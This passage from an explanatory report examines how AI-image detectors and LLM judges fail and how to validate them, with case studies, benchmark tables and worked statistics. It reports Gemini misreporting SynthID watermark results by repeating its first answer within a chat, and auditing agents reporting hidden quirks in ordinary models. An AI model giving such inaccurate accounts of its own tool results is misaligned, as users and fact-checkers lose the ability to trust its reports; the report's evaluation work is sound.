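### What counts as AI-made

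Blachez and colleagues also had AI tools edit each of the 15 pictures twice. One edit was cosmetic, improving the lighting and blurring the background. The other changed the meaning, for example by adding a missile strike on a ship.

The companies disagree about whether a detector should flag cosmetic edits. Ng said that ScamAI classifies a real picture with an AI filter as manipulated. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said that its base model is meant to flag fully generated or heavily edited images, and that other models can catch lighter edits. Whether a flag is correct can therefore depend on what the tool is meant to detect.

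To show how much this matters, the last two columns below count correct verdicts over all 45 pictures, first for the question "Did AI alter this picture?" and then for "Does this picture misrepresent the scene?" Hive is missing because its published results for the heavily edited pictures are inconsistent.

| Tool | Authentic pictures flagged (of 15) | Cosmetic edits flagged (of 15) | Heavy edits flagged (of 15) | Correct on "altered by AI" (of 45) | Correct on "misrepresents the scene" (of 45) |
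|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 | 42 | 31 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 | 38 | 29 |
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 | 35 | 22 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 | 24 | 31 |

AI or Not scores much higher than Sightengine on detecting whether AI altered a picture, but the two score the same on whether the picture misrepresents the scene. Sightengine missed ten heavy edits, which count as errors on both questions.

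The five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 pictures. Unlike disagreements between LLM judges answering the same question, these don't each prove an error, because two tools that disagree about a cosmetic edit may both be right by their own definitions. A user who sees only the label "AI-generated" can't tell whether a tool is wrong or uses a different definition.

Confusing these questions can do harm. During the war, the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to counter false claims that a missile strike had killed or maimed him. Hive rated the clip 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the result as proof that he was dead. Comparisons with other pictures of the café confirmed that the video was authentic. Blachez and colleagues suspect that a filter or light edit had slightly blurred the background. If so, Hive may have detected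 a real alteration that had no bearing on whether Netanyahu was alive.

### Three answers about one photograph

Google's SynthID system puts an invisible watermark in the output of Google's AI tools. Until October 2026, most people could check for the watermark only by asking Gemini, Google's chatbot. The answer depended both on the detector that reads the watermark and on Gemini calling the detector and reporting its result correctly.

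The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide* describes how its reporters used Gemini to check a picture posted by the White House in January 2026. The picture showed the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. Less than an hour before the White House post, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The reporters uploaded the White House file, a cropped and re-encoded copy of it, and Noem's version. Gemini answered that, based on SynthID, Google's AI had probably generated or modified the White House picture and its copy, and that Noem's version appeared to be the original. The Intercept published a story based on that answer.

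Google couldn't reproduce the result, so the reporters asked Gemini again. It now described the White House picture as an authentic photograph. It didn't mention SynthID, although the reporters had asked for it by name, and it described Levy Armstrong as stoic, which fits Noem's version, not the White House's. When they tried once more less than an hour later, Gemini cited SynthID and answered that Google's AI had not made the image, though another company's might have.

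The answers don't establish that the detector contradicted itself. When Gemini called the picture authentic, it may not have used the detector. It may have judged the picture by its appearance, which is a different method with different assumptions. The two answers that cite SynthID do conflict, but a user reading the chat can't tell whether the detector misread the watermark or Gemini misreported a correct reading.

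The reporters had no independent way to test for the watermark and had not kept the wording of their original prompt. They sent Google the files and enough information to search its own logs, but Google never explained the discrepancy.

The claim that someone altered the picture still holds. Noem's version supports it, and so does the account of Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the scene and said she wasn't crying. The White House also called the image a meme. Only the claim that Google's AI altered it depended on Gemini's answer.

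### A working detector behind a faulty chatbot

Six months later, the fact-checking site Lead Stories got conflicting answers about a video and ran a test with files whose origin it knew. The January case had lacked such a test. Schenk writes in *Warning* that he used Gemini to generate a picture of a confused robot and a phone to photograph a confused fact-checker. He then made a short video of each, using Gemini to animate the robot and a camera to film the human.

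Schenk opened four chats, uploaded one file in each and asked whether it had a SynthID watermark. He then uploaded a second file of the opposite origin and repeated the question.

| Uploaded first | Gemini's answer | Uploaded next | Gemini's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photograph | No watermark (correct) | AI picture | No watermark (wrong) |
| AI picture | Watermark (correct) | Real photograph | Watermark (wrong) |
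| AI video | Watermark (correct) | Real video | Watermark (wrong) |
| Real video | No watermark (correct) | AI video | No watermark (wrong) |

Gemini repeated its first answer every time, even though a graphic after each question indicated that it was contacting a detection tool. Colleagues reproduced the fault with other files. It also occurred when a chat included both a picture and a video.

The chatbot gave the correct answer for all four files that came first in a chat, which included both real and AI-made files. The detector could therefore read such files, and the error probably arose somewhere between the detector and the chatbot's reply. Schenk also suspected the integration with the chatbot, and noted that OpenAI offered its own SynthID checker as a separate website.

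Many ordinary tests would miss a fault like this. With a perfect detector, an evaluator who opened a new chat for every file would measure perfect accuracy. But someone who used the same detector to check ten files in one chat, five of them with watermarks, would get ten identical answers, five of them wrong, and asking again in that chat would not help.

On July 16, 2026, Google told Lead Stories that it had released a fix worldwide, and the site's testing appeared to confirm it. The fault probably doesn't explain The Intercept's original result, because Gemini gave The Intercept different verdicts on files in the same chat.

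### Watermark checks without the chatbot

SynthID has also worked well in public. In July 2026, a fake picture of Senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed spread on social media. Fact-checkers at Snopes found a SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake* (2026). The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* adds that the watermark had survived screenshots and sharing across several platforms. That much recompression would have removed most of the evidence that error level analysis (ELA) relies on. Watermarks can be designed to survive such changes, but this one case doesn't show how often they do.

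Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, announced a public SynthID website that works without Gemini. It recognises AI-generated media from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, according to The News International's *Google opens SynthID detector* (2026). Bypassing Gemini removes one component that can fail, and the wider coverage makes a negative result somewhat more informative than when Gemini could recognise only Google's own output. A negative result still doesn't rule out generators outside the scheme.

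False alarms are also possible. Two weeks after the launch, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported that Google's detector had labelled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them said they weren't. Google updated the detector after the investigation, which suggests that it found something to correct. The denials aren't conclusive, however, because a colleague or a phone may have used an AI tool without the politician's knowledge.

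Other companies' checkers may be less robust. Sarwar (2026), in *Meta’s detection tool fails to identify photos generated by its own Muse*, cites a Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector missed more than half of Meta's own AI images after an ordinary edit.

### Pictures that people have shared or photographed again

None of these cases shows how often checkers fail, because people report the surprising ones. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, measured the effect of ordinary handling directly. They collected 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images and sent each through messaging and social platforms two to six times. They also made new digital copies by scanning or photographing printouts, or by photographing the images on screens and projections. They then tested 17 specialised detectors and 10 general vision-language models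 on all three versions. Five of them show the range of results:

| Checker | AI images caught: original | AI images caught: shared | AI images caught: scanned or photographed | Real images passed: original | Real images passed: shared | Real images passed: scanned or photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 88.2% | 98.9% | 98.8% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 98.9% |
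| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 96.2% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 78.9% | 78.8% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 79.4% | 69.2% | 92.7% | 90.0% | 76.9% |

SAFE caught more of the original AI images than any other checker, but fewer of the shared ones. It labeled almost every shared image real, so its Youden's J on those images was about zero. A newsroom might not notice this failure, because if 95% of the pictures it received were real, SAFE would still be right about 94% of the time.

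AIDE was much less accurate than SAFE on the original files, but its accuracy hardly changed with handling. A test on original files alone would have favoured the wrong tool for checking pictures from social media.

The scanned and photographed copies again raise the question of what counts as AI-generated. Li and colleagues labelled every copy by its original source, so a photograph of a screen showing an AI image has the label "AI-generated". DIRE's answer of "real" is wrong about the scene in that photograph, but it is correct about the last device that recorded it, which was a camera.

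People also had trouble with this material. In a test with 192 participants, those who saw news-type subjects such as wars and disasters caught 46% of the original AI images but only 23% of the shared ones. After seeing a few examples, they caught 42% of the shared ones. The vision-language models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The exact figures therefore matter less than the differences in how the checkers responded to the same handling.

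### False alarms on resaved photographs

In that benchmark, sharing images mostly made detectors miss the AI-generated ones. The makers of ScamAI and ZeroGPT described the opposite error, in which a poor-quality file makes a real photograph look generated. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) found that both errors can occur with detectors that look for a particular trace.

Many generators first produce a compact code, which a decoder then turns into pixels. The decoder is one half of an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. A generated image changes very little when passed through the same autoencoder, because it already has the form that this decoder produces, while a photograph changes more.

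The trace is specific to the exact decoder that made the image. On images from four versions of the Stable Diffusion generator, a score based on the right decoder caught 94–100% at a false alarm rate of 5%, while scores based on nearly identical versions of those decoders caught 7–42%. Users rarely know which decoder made a picture, and Pandey found the right one for one generator only after a planned test had failed. A small update to a generator could make this kind of detector out of date.

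Pandey also trained two detectors on real photographs and their autoencoder copies, and set their cutoffs to flag 5% of real photographs. The same cutoffs flagged 14.9% and 18.6% of real photographs that had simply been resaved as JPEGs. In a batch of 1,000 such photographs, that would mean about 150 to 190 false alarms instead of 50.

Choosing a new cutoff using resaved photographs brings the false alarm rate back to 5%, but it can't restore a trace that processing has weakened. Even with the new cutoffs, a resize and a resave together lowered the detection rate by 19 points for one detector and 22.5 for the other. SimLBR, a detector that relies more on the overall content of a picture, stayed close to its original detection rate and flagged no more than 5.7% of processed real photographs. This advantage is specific to these conditions, because the detectors that rely on the trace caught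 some generators' images that SimLBR often missed.

### File formats and sizes that give the answer away

Robustness tests can be invalid if the real and generated files have different histories. Zhou and Wang (2026) report an example in *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, where compression implausibly seemed to help detection. They tested 800 real images and 700 generated ones from GenImage, a widely used collection. One detector, which rebuilt each image with an autoencoder and measured the difference, had an AUC of 0.740 on the original files and 0.762 after heavy JPEG compression.

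GenImage stores its real images as JPEGs and its generated ones as PNGs, a lossless format. When both groups were compressed, the real images had therefore already lost some of the detail that compression removes, while the generated ones had not. Compression changed the two groups differently because of their original file formats rather than because AI had generated one of them.

Zhou and Wang then repeated the test after saving every image as a high-quality JPEG, so that all the files had the same final format. The rise shrank by half, from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of what remained came from BigGAN, an old generator whose small, enlarged images respond oddly to compression. The original rise of 0.022 was small for a sample of this size, so chance may have contributed. The correction changed the detectors' scores on uncompressed images by no more than 0.01, so the format bias had distorted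 the evidence about robustness but barely affected the headline accuracy.

Another detector had a more serious failure, which remained after the correction. It adds a little noise to an image and measures how much a vision model's representation of the image changes, assuming the change is smaller for real photographs. At one noise level, its AUC was 0.931 for BigGAN but 0.408, worse than guessing, for Stable Diffusion 1.5, because the change was smaller for that generator's images than for the photographs. The overall AUC of 0.692 suggested only mediocre performance. At a lower noise level, the assumption held for all seven generators, though only barely for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

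Image size can be an even stronger giveaway than format. Chameleon is a collection of web images that researchers use as a realistic test. Pandey noticed that all 14,863 of its real images are 500 pixels wide, but only one of its 11,170 generated images is. A program that checks only the width would get a nearly perfect score, like the detector that recognised tampered pictures by their TIFF format.

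Existing detectors barely used image size as a shortcut, because they resize or crop every image before analysing it. When Pandey made a version of Chameleon in which size no longer helped distinguish real images from AI-generated ones, SimLBR's detection rate fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. The rate fell by 5.8 points in a control that applied the same resizing and resaving but kept each image's proportions. Only the remaining 2.4 points came from losing the shortcut or from the cropping needed to remove it.

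The method used to remove a size difference can also decide the result. In another collection, Synthbuster, the real photographs are much larger than most of the generated images. One of the new detectors beat SimLBR by 4.4 points when Pandey shrank the photographs to match, but lost by 9.7 points when Pandey cropped them instead. Both comparisons used the same generated images and trained detectors.

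## Safeguards that test the auditor before it is used

Most of the safeguards in this section test an auditor, or the data people validate it on, before anyone relies on its findings. For example, a program that reads only an image's width takes minutes to write, and running one on Chameleon would have exposed the flaw in that collection before anyone used the collection to choose a detector.

### Inputs with known answers

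A known-answer control is an input whose correct finding the tester knows in advance. A positive control has the property the auditor is looking for, and a negative control lacks it. The tester mixes both into ordinary inputs and counts how many the auditor gets right. Positive controls alone are not enough, because an auditor that flags everything will pass them all. Tests on models with planted quirks used only positive controls. When researchers gave an auditor an ordinary model, it reported a hidden quirk about half the time or more.

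Inputs with nothing to find, such as a blank answer or two identical texts, are the most useful negative controls for detecting invalid methods. They test whether the auditor can return an empty result, and nobody has to label them. If an auditor raises no false alarms on n such inputs, its false alarm rate on inputs of that kind is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. For example, the limit is about 5% after 60 inputs with no false alarms and about 1% after 300.

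Controls that require judgment take more work, and the answers assigned to them can be wrong. To create negative controls, Chen and colleagues asked a language model to lengthen scientific claims without changing their meaning. The model added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that the evidence doesn't support. Most annotators saw a change of meaning in 31 of the first 46 pairs. Rewriting the instruction three times didn't solve the problem, but a program that rejected a fixed list of such phrases reduced the number to 5 of 46. Without the annotators, a judge that correctly reacted to the added phrases would have been marked wrong.

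Even then, one of the three annotators usually thought that a more precise description of the same thing changed the claim, while the other two almost never did. A control is useful only if competent people agree on its answer, and Chen and colleagues dropped this kind.

### Null baselines as a routine requirement

A null baseline is a negative control for a whole method or dataset rather than a single input. The tester repeats the full procedure on something that lacks the property and publishes that score beside the auditor's. This tests the assumption that a high score requires the property. Running a do-nothing agent on a benchmark takes almost no work. For a sparse autoencoder, each randomised network requires another round of training and explanation, so adding one to a study of a single network roughly doubles the work.

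For the labels used to validate LLM judges, Chen and colleagues propose three deliberately limited predictors. Two see only length or other surface features, and the third tries to work out how each text was produced. They define a label set's validation power as

validation power = human agreement with the labels − best limited predictor's agreement

with both terms corrected for chance. Suppose that people reach a kappa of 0.60 on some label set and the best limited predictor reaches 0.35. The validation power is 0.25, and a judge with a kappa of 0.40 has shown little that a surface reading could not achieve.

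The predictor needs to see the inputs in the same form as the judge. If good answers come in all lengths, an answer's length alone may barely predict its label, but whether it is the shorter of two may predict it well. Chen and colleagues also shuffle the labels and refit the predictor to measure how much agreement arises by chance. On the public sets of paired answers, shuffled labels gave a kappa of at most 0.026, while the real ones gave 0.095 to 0.348. In another collection, where the labels followed from how the texts had been generated, a limited predictor chose the labelled answer in 99.6% of pairs, so agreement with those labels is almost no evidence of a judge's quality.

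A null baseline can also give false reassurance. Even if three simple predictors fail, a fourth might still find a shortcut. And as the frozen autoencoders showed, a baseline may retain some of the property it is supposed to lack.

### Labels from the inputs the auditor will meet

Standard benchmarks are a poor basis for choosing a judge for a different task. The kappas of the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested were within 13.5 points of each other on MT-Bench but spread over 60.4 points on JudgeBench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had one of the top three published kappas on all three benchmarks.

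A direct alternative is to have people label a random sample of the inputs the auditor will grade, without showing them its verdicts, and then compare their labels with the verdicts. This tests whether error rates measured elsewhere hold for these inputs. It can also find problems that nobody anticipated, since the sample includes whatever is common in real use.

Rare faults make a simple random sample inefficient, so a tester may want to label more of the flagged cases. That works if the tester also labels some unflagged cases and weights the results. In this invented example, an auditor has flagged 500 of 10,000 outputs:

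| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Faulty among those labelled | Estimated faulty in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 200 | 60 (30%) | 150 |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | 300 | 3 (1%) | 95 |

After weighting, the auditor caught an estimated 150 of 245 faulty outputs, a sensitivity of 61%. The unweighted figure from the labelled sample, 60 of 63 or 95%, is too high because each unflagged output in the sample represents far more outputs than each flagged one. The 61% is uncertain because it relies on only three faults found among 300 unflagged outputs. That result is compatible with a true fault rate from about 0.2% to 2.9%, so the sensitivity could be as low as 35% or as high as 88%.

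Wrong labels can also make a good system look bad. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that in the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, agents that confidently solved a task appeared overconfident when the answer key was wrong. After the researchers restricted the test to verified tasks, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved. Having a second person label at least part of the sample can help catch wrong labels, as can checking the cases where the auditor and the label disagree.

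### Prediction-powered inference

A small set of labels can also correct an estimate made from many unlabelled inputs. In 2023, Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), a general method for doing this. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies PPI to AI evaluation.

Suppose that an evaluator wants to know what share of a large batch of answers is faulty. People label 400 answers chosen at random from the batch. The judge grades those 400 and another 10,000, and flags 20% of the 10,000. On the 400 labelled answers, the results are:

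| | People say faulty | People say sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 46 | 38 | 84 |
| Judge passes | 6 | 310 | 316 |
| Total | 52 | 348 | 400 |

The calculation takes three steps:

1. Take the judge's rate on the large set, which is 20%.
2. Measure its average error on the labelled set. The judge flagged 21% and people found 13% faulty, so it was 8 points too high.
3. Subtract the error from the judge's rate, which gives 12%.

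The labels alone would have given 13%. One can also write the PPI estimate as that figure plus an adjustment:

estimate = 13% + λ × (20% − 21%)

The term in brackets shows that the labelled sample happened to contain slightly more flagged answers than the rest of the batch, and therefore probably slightly more faulty ones. Basic PPI sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. With n labelled and N unlabelled answers, this is

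λ = cov(label, verdict) / ((1 + n/N) × var(verdict))

which is about 0.51 here.

| Method | λ | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0 | 13.0% | ±3.3 points |
| Basic PPI | 1 | 12.0% | ±3.2 points |
| PPI++ | 0.51 | 12.5% | ±2.6 points |

Basic PPI gains almost no precision because it gives full weight to this judge, which makes too many mistakes to justify it. PPI++ gives an estimate as precise as one from about 660 labels without a judge.

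PPI needs the labelled answers to be a random sample of the batch being audited. Unlike the Rogan–Gladen correction, it doesn't need the judge's sensitivity and specificity to be the same as on an earlier batch. If the sample is random, the interval is reliable in large samples however bad the judge is. An invalid judge's verdicts would be unrelated to the labels, so λ would be close to zero and the estimate would rest almost entirely on the labels. A λ near zero is therefore a sign that the judge may be invalid.

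The method corrects only the average. In the example, 38 of the judge's 84 flags are still wrong, and someone who deletes every flagged answer gets no benefit from the correction. To compare two models, an evaluator needs labels for both, because a judge can treat the two models' answers very differently, as Fiedler found on biology questions.

PPI also fails if the labelled sample isn't random, for example because people labelled the cases that looked interesting or took the labels from an older batch. Most applications to AI evaluation assume that the evaluator chose the items independently of earlier results, but sites that rank models may use earlier votes to decide which two models people compare next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* extends PPI to this case. Another approach, *Noisy but Valid* (2026), corrects for a judge's error rates, as measured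 on a calibration set. Chen and colleagues point out that its guarantees depend on that set being sound.

### How many labels are enough

The usual objection to these safeguards is cost. RAND describes expert grading as expensive and slow enough to limit large-scale evaluation, but also finds that existing LLM judges diverge from experts, particularly in specialised scientific and safety-critical fields. Expert labels cost the most in those fields, but doing without them is also riskiest there.

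The number of labels needed depends on the precision required and hardly at all on the size of the batch. For a 95% margin of m around a rate p, it is approximately

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) × (1 − r²) / m²

Here r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the labels, and the formula assumes PPI++ with a very large number of unlabelled answers. When the judge and the people flag the same share of answers, r equals kappa. The table gives the worst case, in which half the answers are faulty:

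| 95% margin | No judge | Judge with r = 0.5 | Judge with r = 0.7 | Judge with r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±5 points | 385 | 289 | 196 | 73 |
| ±3 points | 1,068 | 801 | 545 | 203 |
| ±2 points | 2,401 | 1,801 | 1,225 | 457 |

At three minutes each, 385 labels take one person about 19 hours, which most organisations that publish evaluation results can manage. If an expert needs half an hour for each answer, the same number of labels takes 193 hours, and a judge with r = 0.7 would reduce that to 98. A judge with r = 0.5 would reduce the number of labels by only a quarter. The formula becomes unreliable for very small samples, a problem that *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) addresses.

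Measuring how many faults an auditor misses takes much more work. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 points, the tester needs roughly 139 faulty answers. A random sample must contain about 1,070 answers to include that many if 13% of answers are faulty, and about 6,950 if 2% are. For rare faults, the objection that testing takes too much work is a good one, and planted positive controls may be the only practical way to get enough cases.

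Labels can be reused, however. Chen and colleagues had three annotators each label all 478 pairs, for 1,434 labels in total, and used the resulting controls to test seven judges. Testing an eighth judge would require no new human work unless the inputs changed.

### Two checklists from 2026

Norman and colleagues turned their results into a five-step Minimum Viable Validation Protocol for anyone about to deploy a judge. The right-hand column gives an earlier example of what each step can expose.

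| Step | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1. Report kappa or a similar measure beside raw agreement, and treat it as the main figure | A judge that passes everything and is right 90% of the time because 90% of answers are sound |
| 2. Present each pair in both orders and report the preference for one position | Qwen 3 8B's reversed verdicts |
| 3. Repeat the test at least three times at temperature 0, with caching off | Unstable grades, such as Claude Haiku 4.5's |
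| 4. Use at least two benchmarks, covering both preference and correctness | GPT-4o's kappa of 0.309 on JudgeBench |
| 5. If repeatability is above 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 | Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was highly repeatable but had a position bias of 0.125 |

The protocol takes little work to run because it uses public benchmarks that already have labels. But its measure of position bias can miss large effects, because a judge that favours the first answer on some questions and the second on others can score zero. GPT-4o-mini had a position bias of only 0.047 on MT-Bench, well within the limit, yet it changed 38.0% of its verdicts on JudgeBench when the answers swapped places. Reporting the share of changed verdicts on both benchmarks would have revealed this inconsistency.

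The protocol also sets no minimum for kappa, so it would not reject a program that always chose the shorter answer. Such a program would be perfectly repeatable and have no position bias. Its kappa on RewardBench would be about 0.19, which a careful reader would notice.

Chen and colleagues' checklist is mainly about the labels:

| Step | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1. State how each label was obtained | Labels that follow from how the texts were generated |
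| 2. Report the best limited predictor's agreement beside the judge's | RewardBench's tendency to prefer the shorter answer |
| 3. Report human agreement with an interval, and the validation power | A moderate kappa that is as high as people themselves achieve, as on the technical support answers |
| 4. Report the result with shuffled labels | A predictor whose apparent skill is due to chance |
| 5. Test the judge with edits that should change the verdict and edits that shouldn't | The seven judges that missed about two thirds of real changes |
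| 6. Release the record of each label's origin | Shortcuts that only an outsider thinks to look for |

Collections of test images would benefit from the second step too. The steps that require human agreement take more resources. Chen and colleagues' own comparison of public label sets gives the limited predictors' results but not the human ceilings, so readers can't calculate the validation power from it.

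The two lists complement each other, but neither includes a test on answers with no content, so a judge that rewards a blank space could satisfy both. Neither list requires labeled examples of the inputs the judge is meant to assess. There is also little evidence yet that following the lists prevents errors. Norman and colleagues derived their protocol from failures they had already found, so catching those failures isn't an independent test of it.

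### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft of AI 800-2, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. The draft describes the practices as preliminary and their adoption as voluntary.

In July, a network of government bodies in ten jurisdictions, including the UK's AI Security Institute, followed with more specific advice on graders. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the network's first best-practice document. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on the NIST draft and advises evaluators to validate an LLM judge against human judgments on a representative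 sample. It gives the same advice for AI tools that scan transcripts for cheating or for signs that a model has recognised a test. It also suggests using several judges or rubrics, measuring their agreement, and applying prediction-powered inference.

This advice addresses the gap in the two checklists if "representative" means representative of the outputs being graded. The document suggests how to divide test items between tuning and final evaluation, but it sets no sample size or minimum agreement for a judge. An evaluator who checked 20 answers and found poor agreement could therefore claim to have followed the procedure.

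The document is also limited mainly to tests of ability. It excludes red-teaming and tests of how models tend to behave, and it leaves agents largely to other guidance, though it notes that many of its practices apply to them. It therefore mostly does not cover the safety judges that performed close to chance on attacked models' outputs, or the auditing agents that reported quirks in ordinary models.

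None of this guidance is legally binding. The network's document refers to a stricter text, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires developers who sign it to show that their evaluations are reproducible and that the results are valid both within the test and beyond it. But signing is voluntary, and the code's general requirement of validity does not specify what evidence about a grader would satisfy it.

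### Inputs that no test included

All of these safeguards test the auditor on a limited set of inputs, and someone has to think of a control before it can be included. For example, a thousand controls in separate chats would have missed Gemini's faulty watermark answers.

Testing on random samples of real inputs reduces the need to predict which kinds of input will break the method, but the samples can miss rare kinds. If one input in 200 is of a kind that breaks the method, a sample of 400 will contain none of them about 13% of the time. If one in 1,000 is, the sample will contain none 67% of the time. Even when the sample contains one or two, they barely affect the overall error rate, and the tester may dismiss them as ordinary mistakes. Kinds of input that first appear after the test, such as images from a new generator, can't be in the sample.

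The auditor may also change. Norman and colleagues ran their tests within five weeks in March and April 2026, and they warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without notice. They also turned off built-in reasoning in seven of the judges to make the comparison fair, so their figures may not apply to those models with reasoning on. Recording the exact model version and settings lets users see when a validation no longer applies. Rerunning a small set of controls at intervals can reveal some unannounced changes, but only on the kinds of input in the set.

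## Safeguards that check each input and each finding

Since advance tests can't cover every kind of input, other safeguards work during the audit. The simplest is a rule that rejects inputs known to break the method. FotoForensics, for example, refuses uploads from Mobile Safari, and a few lines of code could stop a blank answer from reaching an LLM judge. Such rules cover only problems that someone has already identified. A more flexible check estimates how badly an input has degraded and gives the verdict less weight the worse the damage is.

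### Weighting verdicts by image quality

A viral picture usually circulates in many copies, some much more damaged than others. *Quality-Aware Calibration for AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Guillaro, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes QuAD, a method that uses these differences. QuAD finds copies of a picture online, runs the same detector on each and estimates each copy's quality with a separate program. The detector's score, l, is positive if the copy looks AI-generated and negative if it looks real.

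Guillaro and colleagues used pictures of known origin to learn which scores to expect at each level of quality. They describe the scores of real pictures by a bell curve with mean μ_real and spread σ_real, and those of AI pictures by a second curve. The corrected score measures how much better the AI curve explains l than the real one does:

corrected score = (l − μ_real)² / 2σ_real² − (l − μ_AI)² / 2σ_AI² + log(σ_real / σ_AI)

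QuAD adds up the corrected scores and returns "AI-generated" if the sum is positive. In this invented example, there are one clean copy and four damaged ones, and both spreads are 2:

| Copies | Detector's score for each | μ_real | μ_AI | Corrected score for each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 clean | +2 | −3 | +3 | +3 |
| 4 damaged | −2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |

The raw scores add up to −6, so simply averaging them would classify the picture as real, but the corrected scores add up to +2. If damage made the two curves identical, the corrected score would be zero whatever the detector returned.

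Guillaro and colleagues tested six detectors on copies they had degraded themselves and on copies of real viral pictures. The table gives the average balanced accuracy:

| Basis of the verdict | Degraded in the lab | Real viral pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One random copy | 70.7% | 63.4% |
| Plain average of all copies | 73.2% | 63.0% |
| Copy with the best estimated quality | 77.3% | 66.1% |
| Oldest copy | not applicable | 67.3% |
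| QuAD | 81.6% | 70.3% |

The viral collection has 9,646 copies but only 162 distinct pictures, so QuAD's 3-point lead over the oldest copy could be due to chance. One of the six detectors, CO-SPY, did worse with QuAD than with a plain average (62.3% against 65.7%).

The improvement in confidence is more striking. Guillaro and colleagues measured it by the negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident errors heavily. Lower scores are better, and with natural logarithms, a detector that always answered "50%" would score 0.69. On the viral pictures, the plain average scored 1.27, worse than always answering "50%", while QuAD scored 0.63.

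QuAD still returns a verdict for every picture, even when the sum is barely above zero. It also detects only one kind of out-of-scope input, so a crisp picture from a generator the detector has never seen would get full weight.

The nearest equivalent for LLM judges is to let the judge reject an input. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) tested judges that assess pictures and text on altered items, and let them answer "N/A" when an item was unclear, nonsensical or impossible to assess. GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-VL did so for nearly half of the items in one category, while LLaVA-Critic, a model trained specifically for judging, seldom did. This check depends on the judge noticing the problem, so it is weakest when the judge misreads the input.

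### Methods that can leave a case undecided

*Dual JPEG Compatibility* (Levecque, Butora and Bas, 2024) presents a method for finding edited regions of a picture that can abstain when it has not reached an answer. For each 8-by-8 block, the method searches for an earlier block that would have become exactly this one under the picture's known compression history. If it finds one, it labels the block "compatible". If it rules out every candidate, it labels the block "incompatible", which proves that someone altered it. If the search reaches its time limit first, it labels the block "unsolved".

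The forged photograph from the explanation of error level analysis shows why this works. After the forger's save at step 7, the patch had a value of 35, so its earlier value was between 31.5 and 38.5. That range contains no multiple of 10, the camera's step, so the patch can't have gone through the camera's save. The background's value of 28 is compatible with that save because it comes from 30. But the platform's resave at step 30 made the two values equal, so the patch would then count as compatible too.

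The experiments followed the same pattern. On 60 pictures that had not been recompressed after editing, the method reached a balanced accuracy of 99.98% with no false alarms, compared with 67–76% for three neural networks. When a second, stronger compression followed the edit, its accuracy fell to 50–51%, which is chance level, though it still wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of authentic blocks.

That restraint is valuable, but the method isn't abstaining when it labels forged blocks "compatible" after stronger compression, and a user could easily read that label as a clean result. In their tests, Levecque and colleagues also counted unsolved blocks as manipulated. After a weaker second compression, the method caught most forged blocks, but it labelled nearly all of those "unsolved" rather than "incompatible". Users who treat "unsolved" as an abstention would therefore lose most of these detections,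 but counting it as an accusation would remove the guarantee against false alarms.

The guarantee itself assumes that the analyst knows exactly which software compressed the picture. When Levecque and colleagues searched with a slightly different version of the JPEG calculation, most blocks came out as incompatible or unsolved.

### What abstention costs

Abstention lowers the error rate only by leaving some cases undecided. Suppose that a judge gives 1,000 verdicts on answers with known labels, and that 127 are wrong. The evaluator sorts the verdicts by how uncertain the judge was and accepts only the more certain ones:

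| Verdicts accepted | Wrong | Share of cases decided | Error rate | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 most certain | 8 | 40% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| 700 most certain | 32 | 70% | 4.6% | 6.1% |
| 900 most certain | 82 | 90% | 9.1% | 10.8% |
| All 1,000 | 127 | 100% | 12.7% | 14.6% |

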